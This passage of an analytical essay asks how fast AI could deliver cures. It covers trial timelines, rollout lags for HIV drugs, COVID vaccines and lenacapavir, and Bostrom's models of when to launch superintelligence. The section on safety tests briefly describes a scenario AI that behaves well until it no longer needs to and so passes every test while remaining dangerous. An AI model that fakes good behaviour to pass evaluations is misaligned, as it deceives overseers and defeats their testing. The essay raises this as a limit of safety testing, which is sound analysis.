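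This is a strong example because a reliable forecast before human testing is what AI is supposed to provide. It isn't decisive, though, because the osteoporosis drugs tested so far prevent only some fractures. If a drug prevented nearly all of them, a trial would need to record fewer fractures to show that it works, and Teslo accepts that researchers can stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming.

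Surrogate endpoints, early measurements that reliably predict the outcome patients care about, would save more time. For example, bone density can substitute for fractures in osteoporosis trials, but the effort to qualify it for that use took 12 years. Teslo blames scattered trial data, weak funding and a slow regulatory process, none of which a more capable AI model would fix by itself.

In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026), Emilia Javorsky goes further and denies that a shortage of intelligence is what holds medicine back. Both Javorsky and Amodei have a stake in the question, since Javorsky is a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and Amodei runs a company that sells it. One of Javorsky's arguments is that medical knowledge doubled every 50 years in the 1950s and, by some estimates, every 73 days by 2020, while yearly drug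 approvals stayed flat. This argument is weaker than it looks because the estimate mostly reflects how much people publish, while Amodei's claim is about a few rare discoveries.

Javorsky made a much better case against using COVID as a model in an interview with the Center for Humane Technology. Javorsky pointed out that COVID symptoms appear 7 to 10 days after exposure, while most cancer or Alzheimer's trials have to follow people for five or six years. Scientists had also worked on mRNA technology for over a decade before the pandemic. And more than 90% of treatments that succeed in mice do nothing useful in people, so new molecules still have to be tested in patients. AI could produce many more molecules without increasing the number of patients available for trials.

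Dattani and Trefethen discuss similar issues but are more hopeful about trials. Trefethen sees the main bottlenecks as toxicity, the cost of trials, the manufacture of new kinds of treatment, and health systems that fail to deliver existing treatments. Trefethen thinks AI could reduce the cost of trials by supplying better drugs to test. Unexpected harm is a harder problem, especially when it is rare or appears late.

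The COVID vaccines show how difficult it is to detect rare harms before approval. Their trials had 30,000 or more participants each, and inflammation of the heart later turned out to affect about 1 person in 100,000. If half of the participants in a 30,000-person trial get the vaccine, the expected number of cases is 0.15. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, researchers would have to vaccinate about 300,000 people. A dying patient may reasonably accept an unknown risk of that size, but a healthy person who plans to take an anti-ageing pill every day for decades has more reason to worry. The pill's harms might also take decades to appear.

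Bostrom also thinks AI that falls short of AGI is unlikely to cut death rates quickly, because many new treatments have to pass long trials and then take more time to reach the whole world. An effective anti-ageing therapy would be an exception, which Bostrom considers more plausible if AGI is still several decades away. In Bostrom's models, however, death rates drop as soon as a superintelligence launches successfully. That leaves no time for trials, so the models are too optimistic unless superintelligence can do without most trials.

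### Whether simulation could replace trials

Some people think AI could get round the bottlenecks. A commenter on *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, doubts that anyone can be sure the bottlenecks are unavoidable, since AI would apply many times more thought than civilisation has ever given to one topic. A reader who replied to Teslo at Asimov Press suggests better simulations and lab-grown organs. If a computer model could predict how a drug would act in a given person, researchers could rule out failures in advance, replace some placebo groups with predictions and perhaps eventually skip a trial phase.

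Javorsky answers that covering the Earth in computer chips would not be enough to simulate one minute of a human body. That may rule out tracking every atom, but a useful model doesn't need that much detail. AlphaFold, for example, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from structures that biologists had spent decades measuring. In an interview republished as AI Nexus Daily's *Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?* (2026), Javorsky names two more modest kinds of simulation, virtual cells and "digital twins" of patients, among the exciting uses of AI.

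The shortage of data is a more serious objection. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* argues that no model can simulate the course of a disease that nobody has fully recorded in a living body. Measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so a biopsy gives researchers a single snapshot of a tumour that keeps changing. Teslo adds that better models need data from human trials, which arrive only as fast as the trials run. Teslo therefore proposes making small early trials easier to start, as Australia does by letting most of them go ahead once an ethics committee approves them and the regulator is notified. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that trial sites in Australia start about twice as fast as in the United States.

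A good test of simulation would be to publish predictions for 50 Phase III trials before the results are known. At Teslo's average rate, someone who predicted success every time would be right about 29 times. If the trials included some unfamiliar diseases and new kinds of drug, a model that was right 47 times would provide strong support for smaller trials. The model should also predict the size of each benefit and the common side effects. Testing it on old trials would prove much less, because their results may have been in its training data. Even 50 correct predictions would provide almost no evidence about harms that affect one person in 100,000.

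Testing an anti-ageing drug could take decades. Insilico reported in 2026 that rentosertib lowered patients' biological age on six "ageing clocks", which estimate age from measurements of the body. Trials could be short if such clocks were valid surrogates for lifespan, but researchers would first have to show that people whose readings fall after taking a drug live longer.

### One molecule, three timetables

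Suppose an AI system finds a promising molecule in January 2027 and the molecule turns out to work. The approval date then depends on the procedure:

| | Normal | Shortened | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | 18 months | 12 months | 2 months |
| Trials in people | 7.5 years | 4 years | 6 months |
| Review | 12 months | 6 months | 1 month |
| Approval | January 2037 | July 2032 | October 2027 |

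The normal timetable uses OpenAI's average for trials. The shortened one allows six months for Phase I, a year for Phase II and, in line with Xu's lower estimate, three years from the start of Phase III to approval. The emergency timetable totals nine months, the same as for the COVID vaccines. The other figures are assumptions.

The emergency timetable suits an infection, where patients fall ill or recover within weeks. If the molecule were instead a cancer drug, and its trial had to show that patients live longer over five years, the same two months of preparation and one month of review would lead to approval in April 2032. That is only three months earlier than on the shortened timetable with a surrogate endpoint. Emergency rules reduce the time spent on paperwork and waiting for decisions, but the trial must still follow patients for as long as the disease takes to progress. These rules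 also tend to give less than full approval. For example, American regulators first allowed the COVID vaccines under a temporary emergency authorisation.

An optimistic approval date for the cancer cure is therefore 2032, and a typical one is 2037, though some clinics would still lack the drug after approval. Both dates assume that the drug succeeds in trials. A single molecule that enters trials has a 10% chance of approval, and a developer who starts again after a Phase III failure loses most of a decade.

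Testing several molecules at once is the obvious remedy, and this may be where AI does most to bring the approval date forward. If each molecule has an independent 10% chance of success, developers need to test seven for a better-than-even chance that at least one succeeds, and 22 for a 90% chance. If AI doubles the success rate to 20%, those numbers fall to four and 11.

Testing more molecules requires more patients, but a platform trial reduces the number needed by comparing several treatments with one shared control group. Testing five drugs this way takes six equal groups of patients, while separate trials would take ten. Britain's RECOVERY trial used this design to test about a dozen COVID treatments in two years. The candidates have to work in different ways, because molecules aimed at the same wrong target would all fail.

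## Checking who gets a treatment that arrives after the deaths have begun

If regulators approve the cancer cure in 2032, many people who need it will still be waiting years later. The delivery lag is the time from a treatment's approval until it reaches most of the people who need it. The best evidence about how long it lasts comes from epidemics in which a remedy arrived after the deaths had begun. Three well-documented cases are HIV drugs, COVID-19 vaccines and lenacapavir, a new drug that prevents HIV.

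### HIV drugs in southern Africa

By 1996, doctors knew a combination of three antiretroviral drugs could keep people with HIV alive. A year's supply cost more than $10,000, far more than African health services could pay. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a generic combination for about $350 a year, and competition between generic manufacturers then lowered prices further.

The treatment was usable in Africa before it was affordable there. *Cost-Effectiveness of Highly Active Antiretroviral Therapy in South Africa* (Badri, Maartens and colleagues, 2005) reports on 292 people in Cape Town who received it between 1995 and 2000. According to *HAART* (2005), a summary of that study, South Africa's public health system did not offer the treatment during those years.

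After drug prices fell and international donors began to pay, neighbouring countries expanded treatment at very different speeds. Botswana launched a national programme in December 2001 and by 2005 was treating 85% of the people who needed the drugs. Namibia reached 71%, and South Africa, with a similar epidemic and resources per person, reached 23%.

The main reason was political. In 1999 President Thabo Mbeki called the antiretroviral AZT toxic, and he later questioned whether HIV causes AIDS. His government restricted the use of nevirapine, a drug that protects babies from infection at birth, even though the manufacturer had offered it free. It also obstructed a $72 million grant for the province of KwaZulu-Natal.

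In *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008) estimated how many people died because South Africa delayed treatment. For each year from 2000 to 2005, they multiplied the number of AIDS deaths by the gap between the share of patients the country could feasibly have treated and the share it did treat. In 2004, for example, 320,000 people died of AIDS. The country treated under 10% of those in need and could have treated 40%, so the researchers attributed 30% of the deaths, or 96,000, to the delay. Their total for the six years was 334,300 deaths. At an average of 6.7 extra years of life per treated patient, that is about 2.2 million life-years lost. Using a similar method, they estimated that about 35,000 babies caught HIV because their mothers did not get nevirapine.

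The estimated toll depends heavily on how much treatment coverage was feasible. Chigwedere and colleagues assumed that coverage could have risen from 5% in 2000 to 50% in 2005. With a ceiling of 40%, the toll falls to 226,800, and with 70%, roughly what Namibia achieved, it rises to 503,300. The death counts are also uncertain. Chigwedere and colleagues used 290,000 for 2003, while *HAART* gives 370,000.

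The method probably gives too low a figure in one respect, because most of the people who died in 2005 were among the 77% who went without treatment. Raising coverage from 23% to 50% would have reached 27 of every 77 of them, or about 112,000 people instead of the estimated 86,400.

In a separate calculation, the economist Nicoli Nattrass used a better benchmark, the Western Cape, a South African province that defied national policy and gave out the drugs. According to AIDSTruth's *New study confirms that AIDS denialism caused more than 330 000 deaths*, Nattrass found that the rest of the country could have prevented 343,000 deaths by matching it. Nattrass covered nine years and Chigwedere and colleagues covered six, so their totals agree less closely than they seem to, but both support a toll in the hundreds of thousands.

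*The adequacy of policy responses to the treatment needs of South Africans*, a case study of 1999 to 2008, found that even after the government had adopted a comprehensive treatment plan, many hundreds of thousands of people were still without the drugs or had died waiting for them. Counting from 1996, the delivery lag was at most nine years in Botswana and longer in South Africa.

### COVID-19 vaccines

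The first person to get a COVID-19 vaccine outside a trial received it on 8 December 2020. Rich countries had signed purchase agreements with several manufacturers before anyone knew which vaccines would work, and those contracts gave them priority for much of the early supply.

COVAX, an international scheme for sharing vaccines, aimed to cover 20% of the population of poorer countries by the end of 2021. It relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. When a severe wave hit India in spring 2021, the government held back exports for most of the rest of the year. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) add in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* that companies failed to meet their contracts with COVAX, that some doses arrived close to their expiry dates, and that people in many countries were reluctant to be vaccinated.

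After one year, 68.8% of people in high-income countries were fully vaccinated, compared with 3.57% in low-income countries. Africa was still short of doses well into the next year. *COVID-19 Vaccines*, a study of how fairly countries shared the early supply, reports that the World Health Organization's African region had received 625 million doses by June 2022, two-thirds of them through COVAX. That was 40% of what the region needed to vaccinate 70% of its people.

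To estimate how many lives the vaccines saved, Watson and colleagues modelled the epidemic in 185 countries and territories, excluding China. The model divides each population by age and moves people from susceptible to exposed, infectious and recovered, then back to susceptible as immunity fades. Nobody can observe every infection, so the researchers looked for the level of transmission over time that would produce each country's deaths, given the vaccines it used. They then simulated the same epidemic without vaccines and counted the extra deaths.

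The answer was 14.4 million deaths averted in the first year when they used officially reported COVID-19 deaths, and 19.8 million when they used excess deaths, the number above what a normal year would bring. For the larger figure, they then increased vaccination in the countries that had missed their targets:

| | Low-income countries | All countries modelled |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths that vaccines averted | 180,300 | 19.8 million |
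| Further deaths averted if COVAX had met its 20% target | 81,750 | 156,900 |
| Further deaths averted if every country had met WHO's 40% target | 200,000 | 599,300 |

Meeting the COVAX target would therefore have averted 45% more deaths in low-income countries than vaccines actually did. The 45% is not a share of all deaths. Low-income countries had about 1.09 million excess deaths between the start of the pandemic and December 2021, so the 81,750 are about 7.5% of the total, and the 200,000 about 18%.

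The weakest part of the model is its scenario without vaccines, in which Watson and colleagues assumed that people would have mixed as much as they really did. But many rich countries lifted restrictions because most of their people had been vaccinated. Without vaccines, governments would probably have kept more restrictions and frightened people would have stayed at home, so the model is likely to overstate the lives saved, especially in rich countries. The published range of 19.1 to 20.4 million lives saved is so narrow only because it leaves out this uncertainty.

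In poor countries the difficulty is counting the dead. Watson and colleagues estimate that vaccines averted about 20,000 deaths in low-income countries using reported deaths, and about nine times as many using excess deaths. Many of those countries don't register most deaths, so the excess figures come from another model. Watson and colleagues also assumed that infected people of the same age face the same risk of dying everywhere, though hospitals differ greatly.

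In the target scenarios, the researchers multiplied each country's actual vaccinations by a constant, so a country that began late still begins late, though earlier doses could have saved more people. The model also adds the extra doses without taking any from rich countries, so it can't show how many lives a different division of the same supply would have saved.

### Lenacapavir

Lenacapavir is an injection that protects people from HIV for six months. In two large trials, 4,313 people received it and two became infected, according to Gilead's *Yeztugo® (Lenacapavir) Is Now the First and Only FDA-Approved HIV Prevention Option* (2025). The FDA approved it on 18 June 2025. Five months later, Zambia and Eswatini each received roughly 500 doses, according to Graphic Online's *First doses of HIV prevention drug lenacapavir delivered to Zambia, Eswatini*. Health workers in the two countries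 gave the first injections in December.

Supply has grown slowly since then. More than 189,000 people in ten countries had received a first injection by late November 2026, according to *HIV prevention*, a report on the Ghanaian news site YEN.com.gh. The advocacy group AVAC (2026) estimated a possible market of 1.5 million person-years for 2026 in the first countries to adopt the drug, so perhaps one potential user in eight has started. AP's *Promising New HIV-prevention Drug is Hard to Find Where It’s Most Needed* (2026) reports that a clinic in Mbarara, Uganda, where about one adult in ten has HIV, received 40 doses in April and 70 in June. The second batch ran out within ten days.

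Manufacturing capacity was not the main limit on supply, if Gilead's own figures are right. AVAC lists an annual capacity of 2.5 million person-years, if buyers order that much, but the Global Fund and the American aid programme PEPFAR ordered only 600,000 for 2026. Gilead's price to the Global Fund is confidential and rumoured to be $100 per person a year. At that price, the other 1.9 million person-years would have cost $190 million. But money may not be the only obstacle. Doctors Without Borders' *Gilead is not doing enough to expand access to groundbreaking HIV prevention* describes a year of failed attempts to buy the drug directly from Gilead.

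The FDA tentatively approved the first generic version of Gilead's HIV prevention drug in November 2026, and a shipment reached Zambia on 25 November. The generic should cost about $40 a year, compared with a US list price of $28,218 for the original. ABC News' *Generic HIV prevention drug arrives in Zambia* (2026) reports that Gilead signed royalty-free licences with six generic manufacturers eight months before its own drug was approved. The early licensing helps explain why the generic arrived well before mid-2027, when AVAC had expected it.

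The licences cover 120 countries but leave out Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Peru, where volunteers took part in the trials. According to Doctors Without Borders, a quarter of new HIV infections occur in excluded countries.

Even where generic lenacapavir is allowed, its rollout could be delayed. A person starting the drug has to take four tablets over the first two days along with the injections, and Make Medicines Affordable's *Lenacapavir* (2026) warns that a lack of these tablets could undermine the rollout. Existing users could keep getting their injections, but new ones couldn't start in the approved way.

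### Whether the lag has shortened

The first doses now reach Africa much sooner than they did in the 1990s. Reaching most of the people who need them is another matter:

| | HIV combination therapy | COVID-19 vaccines | Lenacapavir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of use in rich countries | 1996 | December 2020 | June 2025 |
| Example of early public supply in Africa | Botswana, December 2001 | Ghana, February 2021 | Zambia and Eswatini, November 2025 |
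| Wait for that supply | Over 5 years | Under 3 months | 5 months |
| Coverage later on | After 9 years, 85% of those in need in Botswana and 23% in South Africa | After 1 year, 3.57% of people in low-income countries | After 17 months, about one in eight potential users |

Cheap generics of lenacapavir also came faster, about 17 months after its approval, compared with roughly five years for combination therapy. But the Global Fund hopes to reach only three million people by the end of 2028, three and a half years after approval, and it may not reach that many.

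A country's wealth doesn't ensure a short lag either. The FDA approved the first drug for preventing HIV, a daily pill, in 2012. Ten years later, doctors had prescribed a preventive drug to only 36% of the Americans who qualified for one. Gilead blames stigma, low awareness and the difficulty of taking a pill every day. An injection twice a year should help with the difficulty of daily pills.

The wait for first deliveries has shortened, but it is too early to say whether the delivery lag has too. An early shipment of the cancer cure to a poor country would therefore be weak evidence about when most patients there will get it.

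### Which causes AI could remove

AI could probably help most with manufacturing. It could find cheaper ways to make a molecule, design drugs that need no refrigeration, and help engineers get new factories running sooner. It could also forecast demand, which matters because Gilead needs six to nine months to fill an order. But better forecasts would not have been enough for lenacapavir, because somebody still had to pay for the doses.

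High prices are only partly a technical problem. The US list price of lenacapavir is about 700 times the generic price, and a patent accounts for much of that gap. AI might help a competitor design a different molecule with the same effect, which would lower the price. It could equally help one company patent hundreds of treatments. Licensing lenacapavir required a decision by the patent holder, which no scientific advance would have made unnecessary.

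Providing the injections in clinics is harder still, because staff have to test each person for HIV before giving each one. South Africa received 37,920 doses but delayed its rollout from March or April 2026 to June because the logistics took longer than planned, according to allAfrica's *South Africa Receives Lenacapavir, but Rollout Is Delayed*. AI could plan deliveries and train staff, but it could do less about fear. For example, when South Africa first offered preventive pills to sex workers, police used the pills as evidence to profile and detain them.

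More intelligence would have helped least with the political causes. Mbeki's government had access to the scientific consensus on HIV and rejected it. Modern Ghana's *Twice-a-year HIV prevention shots begin in Africa* reports that the United States declined to supply lenacapavir to South Africa because the two governments disagreed over other policies, even though South Africans had taken part in the trials. Both governments had the basic facts, though an AI adviser might have given them better arguments for acting differently.

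### Which causes a catastrophe would worsen

A catastrophe would make treatments harder to manufacture and deliver by killing workers and cutting off power, transport and raw materials. The danger is greater when production is concentrated. For example, the first generic lenacapavir comes from one Indian company, Dr. Reddy's, so until other companies make it too, a disaster in India could interrupt the cheap supply for dozens of countries.

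Governments would also be more likely to keep medicines for their own people. India restricted vaccine exports during a pandemic that, according to Watson and colleagues' figures, had killed about one person in 350 in the countries they modelled by the end of 2021. The survivable catastrophe in the earlier example kills one person in five. Contracts signed in advance might offer some protection, and the WHO Pandemic Agreement is an attempt to arrange sharing beforehand, but a frightened government can still block exports.

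Donors could also disappear. Much of the lenacapavir in Africa depends on the Global Fund and the United States, and American aid cuts have already damaged African health programmes without a global catastrophe. Patents might matter less, since survivors could ignore them, but to copy a drug they would still need a working factory and people who know how to run it.

### Observed access rates in the basic sum

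The COVID-19 figures give two real values for a, the share of survivors who get access. In the basic example, an average of 754 of the original 1,000 people are alive when the cure arrives in year 10. If access matches vaccination rates after one year, 519 of them get the cure at the high-income countries' rate and 27 at the low-income countries' rate. These are early figures, and both would rise with time, but the gap of 492 people is twice the average of 246 who die before the cure exists.

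The low rate also suggests that the earlier example of a survivable catastrophe was too optimistic for poor countries. It assumed that a catastrophe would cut access from 60% to 20%, so 148 of the 738 people alive would get the cure. In the first year of COVID-19 vaccination, low-income countries reached only 3.57%, even with the world's factories and governments intact. At that rate, only 26 of the 738 would get the cure.

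This calculation still understates the harm a delivery lag does to the sick, because it uses the background death rate of a whole population, and people who already have the cancer die at a much higher rate. If 20% of them died each year without the cure, then of 1,000 patients alive on the day of approval, 800 would survive a one-year lag and 328 a five-year lag. After nine years, which is how long Botswana may have waited for HIV drugs, 134 would be left.

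## Weighing the deaths caused by delay against the risk of launching

If so many patients die while they wait, people have a reason to hurry towards the AI that would produce the cures, even if hurrying is dangerous. In a working paper released in February 2026, Bostrom uses a series of models to try to work out how much danger would be worth accepting. The models compare the risk that people alive today will die of ordinary causes before superintelligent AI is fully deployed (the "launch") with the risk that they will die in a launch that goes wrong.

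Critics of AI development often liken it to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky heart surgery. A healthy person has no reason to play Russian roulette, but a heart patient will die of the disease without surgery. The patient may still be wise to wait if a better surgeon is on the way.

### Whether to launch at all

The simplest model allows only two choices, launching now or never. Launching raises average life expectancy, adjusted for quality of life, if the risk that it kills everyone is below

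1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is background mortality before the launch and m₁ is the yearly chance of dying after a successful one. The quality of a year of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ afterwards. If the death rate never changes, life expectancy is one divided by that rate, so a remaining life expectancy of 40 years means m₀ is 1/40, or 2.5% a year.

Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average, instead of 40. If life is no better than before, launching is the better choice as long as the risk of launching is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If the launch extended remaining life to only 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Doubling the quality of life raises these limits to 98.6% and 66.7%.

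The 97% figure has alarmed many readers. Bostrom told one of them that it would be highly misleading to call such a risk acceptable based on this model, which shows only that launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk is below 97%. The model leaves out how the extra years are shared and whether the thousandth year of life is worth as much as the fiftieth. It also doesn't address whether anyone may impose such a risk on other people or end the prospects of future generations.

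### When to launch

Researchers may be able to make AI safer if they have more time. Suppose that P is the risk of launching today and D is the amount by which it would fall over the next year. Putting the launch off for that year gives each living person one more year of ordinary life. It also makes the launch more likely to succeed, which is worth D × 1/m₁ years on average. Against this, each person has a chance m₀ of dying before the launch and losing what it offered, which was (1 − P) × 1/m₁ years. Waiting is better if

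1 + D/m₁ > m₀(1 − P)/m₁

Multiplying both sides by m₁ gives a simple rule. Keep waiting as long as

D > m₀(1 − P) − m₁

Take m₀ as 1/40 and m₁ as 1/1,400, and let the risk start at 50% and fall at a continuous rate of 10% a year. At the start, the risk falls by 5 percentage points a year, while the right-hand side is only about 1.2 points, so waiting is clearly better. Later, each year of research removes less risk, and an ordinary death costs more because the person would have had a better chance of surviving the launch. The two sides are equal when

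P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + 0.1) = 0.0243/0.125 = 19.4%

The risk reaches that level after about nine and a half years. The formula in the paper's appendix gives the same result. Bostrom's table lists 9.4 years because its 10% improvement reduces each year's risk to 90% of the previous year's, which is slightly faster than a continuous 10% decline.

Applied to 1,000 people, the example with the continuous rate looks like this:

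| Launch | Risk at launch | Deaths from ordinary causes before it | Expected deaths in the launch | Average remaining years of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 0 | 500 | 700 |
| Year 5 | 30% | 118 | 268 | 866 |
| Year 9.5 | 19% | 211 | 152 | 899 |
| Year 20 | 7% | 393 | 41 | 807 |
| Year 30 | 2% | 528 | 12 | 666 |

The 152 deaths in the middle row are an average. There is a 19% chance that all 789 people still alive die together and an 81% chance that none of them does.

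By year 30, the launch is nearly safe, but so many people have died waiting that launching immediately would have given a higher average remaining lifespan. Launching in year 5 or year 15 instead of the best date, year 9.5, lowers that average by less than 4%. Someone with other reasons to wait, such as concern for later generations, could therefore add several years with little loss to people alive today.

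Slower safety progress can either lengthen the best wait or remove the reason to wait at all. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is 3.9 years if the risk halves every year and 9.4 years if it falls by 10% a year. But if the risk falls by only 1% a year, in the model it is best to launch at once, despite even odds of killing everyone, because waiting would reduce the risk too little. Long waits are best when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow but not hopeless. At 95% risk and 1% progress, the best wait is about 31.4 years. The published table lists 14.3, a misprint reported under Bostrom's online version by a reader who rebuilt the model, and the formula confirms the correction.

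Better safety research matters more than the exact launch date. If researchers reduce the risk by 10% a year, launching at the best date gives people an average of about 910 years of life. If they could halve the risk every year, the average would be about 1,230 years.

### How discounting, quality of life and caution change the date

The basic model values a year of life in the year 3000 as much as one next year. Many people care less about distant benefits, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3% a year, the 1,400 expected years after a successful launch are worth about 33 years today, while the 40 expected years of an ordinary remaining life are worth 18. Success is then worth less than twice an ordinary remaining life, rather than 35 times. If the only choice is to launch now or never, the highest risk worth taking drops from 97% to 44%.

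Bostrom then assumes that life after the launch is better than life before it, which favours an earlier date. Further models add risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately, even though the average outcome is the same as declining. The paper represents this by raising the discounted years to the power of 0.74, a value from health economics, so that ten times as many discounted years count as about 5.5 times as good.

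With safety improving by 10% a year, the best waits are:

| Version of the model | Starting risk of 20% | Starting risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years |
| 3% discount rate, life ten times as good | None | 4.1 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good, risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

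A better life after launch can shorten the best wait, but only to a limit. Even if that life were infinitely good, with a starting risk of 50%, the best wait would still be about three and a half years, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

Discounting the future more heavily favors a later launch when the only benefit is longer life, because most of the extra years are far away. But when life also becomes much better, an impatient person wants the improvement sooner. If life becomes twice as good, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

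Discounting changes the best launch date far more when safety improves slowly. At a starting risk of 50% and progress of 0.1% a year, the best choice without discounting is to launch at once. With a 3% discount rate, it is to wait 142 years, by which time everyone the model is supposed to serve would almost certainly be dead. Someone who is unsure about both the discount rate and the speed of progress can't get a useful launch date from the model.

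### A pause once AGI exists

In the models so far, people could launch at any time and safety improves steadily. A more realistic version separates the years before anyone can build AGI from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it fully. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up at the start of the pause, since researchers could study the actual system and get its help, and then to slow down as they run out of easy problems.

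In one of the paper's eight scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk of launching it falls by 10% a year until then, so a starting risk of 50% drops to about 30% by the time AGI arrives. The risk then falls at an annual rate of 70% for 0.3 years, 25% for one year, 10% for five years and 2% from then on. The best pause before launching is 1.3 years, which brings the risk down to about 15%. If the starting risk is 20%, the best pause is 0.3 years.

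These lengths depend on the model's assumptions, so they are not independent evidence that a short pause is best. The pauses of 3.6 months and 1.3 years end exactly when the assumed periods of fast progress end. Across the eight scenarios and seven starting risks, pausing is best in 44 cases, and in 32 of those the pause ends when one of these periods does. If the early burst of progress lasted three years instead of a few months, the best pauses would be longer. The model gives a good reason to pause just after AGI arrives, but it can't predict how long the fast progress will last.

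It also gives a reason to reach AGI sooner. If people in the same scenario could build AGI immediately instead of in five years, the best plan, starting from a 50% risk, would be to build it immediately and then pause for about four years. They would still launch eleven months before AGI would otherwise have arrived. This argument depends on the burst of progress being real and on developers pausing to use it, because rushing to AGI is risky without the pause.

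Death rates may change during the pause too. AI just short of AGI could make the world more dangerous by helping people build bioweapons or by provoking a war. In the five-year scenario with a starting risk of 80%, doubling the death rate during the pause shortens the best pause from 3 years to 1.3. If medicine instead cut the death rate to 1 in 1,400 before the launch, the best pause with a starting risk of 50% would grow from 1.3 years to 6.1.

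The last model adds safety tests. Nobody knows how dangerous the new system is, so the decision-maker starts by treating seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely, which gives an average of 50%. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its actual risk, so one with a 20% risk passes four times out of five. Leaving aside any safety work between tests, one pass lowers the estimated risk from 50% to about 20%, and a second lowers it to about 12%. One failure raises it from 50% to about 80%.

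Testing lets people launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it fails, instead of choosing a launch date in advance. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another scenario, where AGI already exists, testing shortens the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk slightly, but people are better off overall because they gain time. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. The tests also have to be hard to fool. The AI in *AI 2027*'s race ending behaves well until it no longer needs to, and a system like that could pass every test while its true risk stayed close to 100%.

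### Badly made pauses

Bostrom describes the practical implication as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that we should reach AGI quickly and then be prepared to slow down before full deployment. He does not recommend any specific policy, partly because a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

A pause that comes too early may achieve little and leave people unwilling to pause again when it would help. Developers may move to countries with weaker rules or continue in secret. If the rules exempt national security, the work may shift to the military, with less public oversight and more interest in weapons. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that AI progress is explosive when it ends. A temporary pause could also become permanent, or require an enforcement system that governments later use to control people in other ways.

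The case for a pause depends largely on who pauses. A company with a clear lead could use some of it for extra safety work, and its pause would end once a rival caught up. Bostrom finds this option relatively attractive, but the leading companies are only a few months apart, so the pause would be short. A government moratorium could last longer, but it could also continue after the reason for it had gone. An international ban would stop work from moving abroad, but it carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent because no country would be left to continue the work. The United States and China might agree on something narrower, such as suspending large training runs for a fixed time while inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle.

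One commenter on Bostrom's post objects that many of these dangers would arise only if a pause failed. An effective ban would also cover research into chips and algorithms, for example, so no stock of unused advances would build up. The objection is fair when the list is used to argue for speed. But someone deciding whether to campaign for a pause has to consider what kind of pause is likely to result.

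Under the model, repeating the calculation each year would not delay the launch forever, though another commenter feared it would always give people a reason to wait a few more years. In the worked example, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 19.4%, no matter who does the calculation or when, so after one year the remaining wait is one year shorter. Bostrom identifies a more realistic way the launch could be delayed forever. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, a few decades of delay will suit them, and their successors may feel the same.

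### Counting humanity's survival or economic growth

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) asks when to deploy a superintelligence if the aim is to ensure that humanity survives, rather than to help people alive now live longer. Ordinary deaths then don't count against waiting. The danger of waiting is that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, might destroy humanity before a superintelligence can help prevent it.

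Bostrom's rule becomes Binder's if m₀ is replaced with the yearly risk of extinction from other causes and m₁ is set to zero. Suppose that yearly risk is 0.2%, and the risk from AI again starts at 50% and falls at a continuous 10% a year. The best time to launch is then after about 32 years, when the risk from AI has fallen to 2%. People who cared only about their own lifespans would launch about 23 years earlier, at a risk of 19%.

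The gap between 2% and 19% fits Binder's conclusions. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that it would be rational for selfish actors to accept much more risk. Better safety techniques could then backfire. If they cut the risk from 60% to 15%, a selfish developer who would have held back might launch, even though humanity would do better to wait.

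*How do AI timelines affect existential risk* makes a similar but simpler comparison and concludes that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce total risk to humanity if AI is more dangerous than all other threats combined, and to increase it otherwise. This is a useful first check, but it leaves out how fast either risk is changing, which matters because a large risk from AI is a reason to wait only if waiting reduces it.

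The economist Jones (2024) considers AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction in every year of use, so the choice is how long to run it rather than when to launch it. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to people. A society that is already rich gains little from doubling its income again and would be foolish to risk extinction for it. If AI also reduces death rates, Jones finds that people should tolerate far more risk, because longer life holds its value better than extra consumption as people get richer.

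### A ceiling on risk and a deadline for progress

None of these models yields a specific rule for regulators. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies two promises that a government might want to make at once. The first is to keep the risk of catastrophe below a ceiling every month. The second is to reach each advance in AI by a deadline, so that a rival doesn't take the lead. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has suggested a ceiling of 1% a month for each company, which would still allow each one a risk of about 11% over a year.

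In Gan's model, a laboratory divides its computing power among serving customers, improving its AI and researching safety. Using a powerful AI and moving to a stronger one both carry risk. Slowing down spreads the same improvements over more months, which increases the risk from use and leaves the risk from moving to stronger AIs unchanged. A pause prevents new risks from stronger AIs while it lasts, but the existing AI can still do harm.

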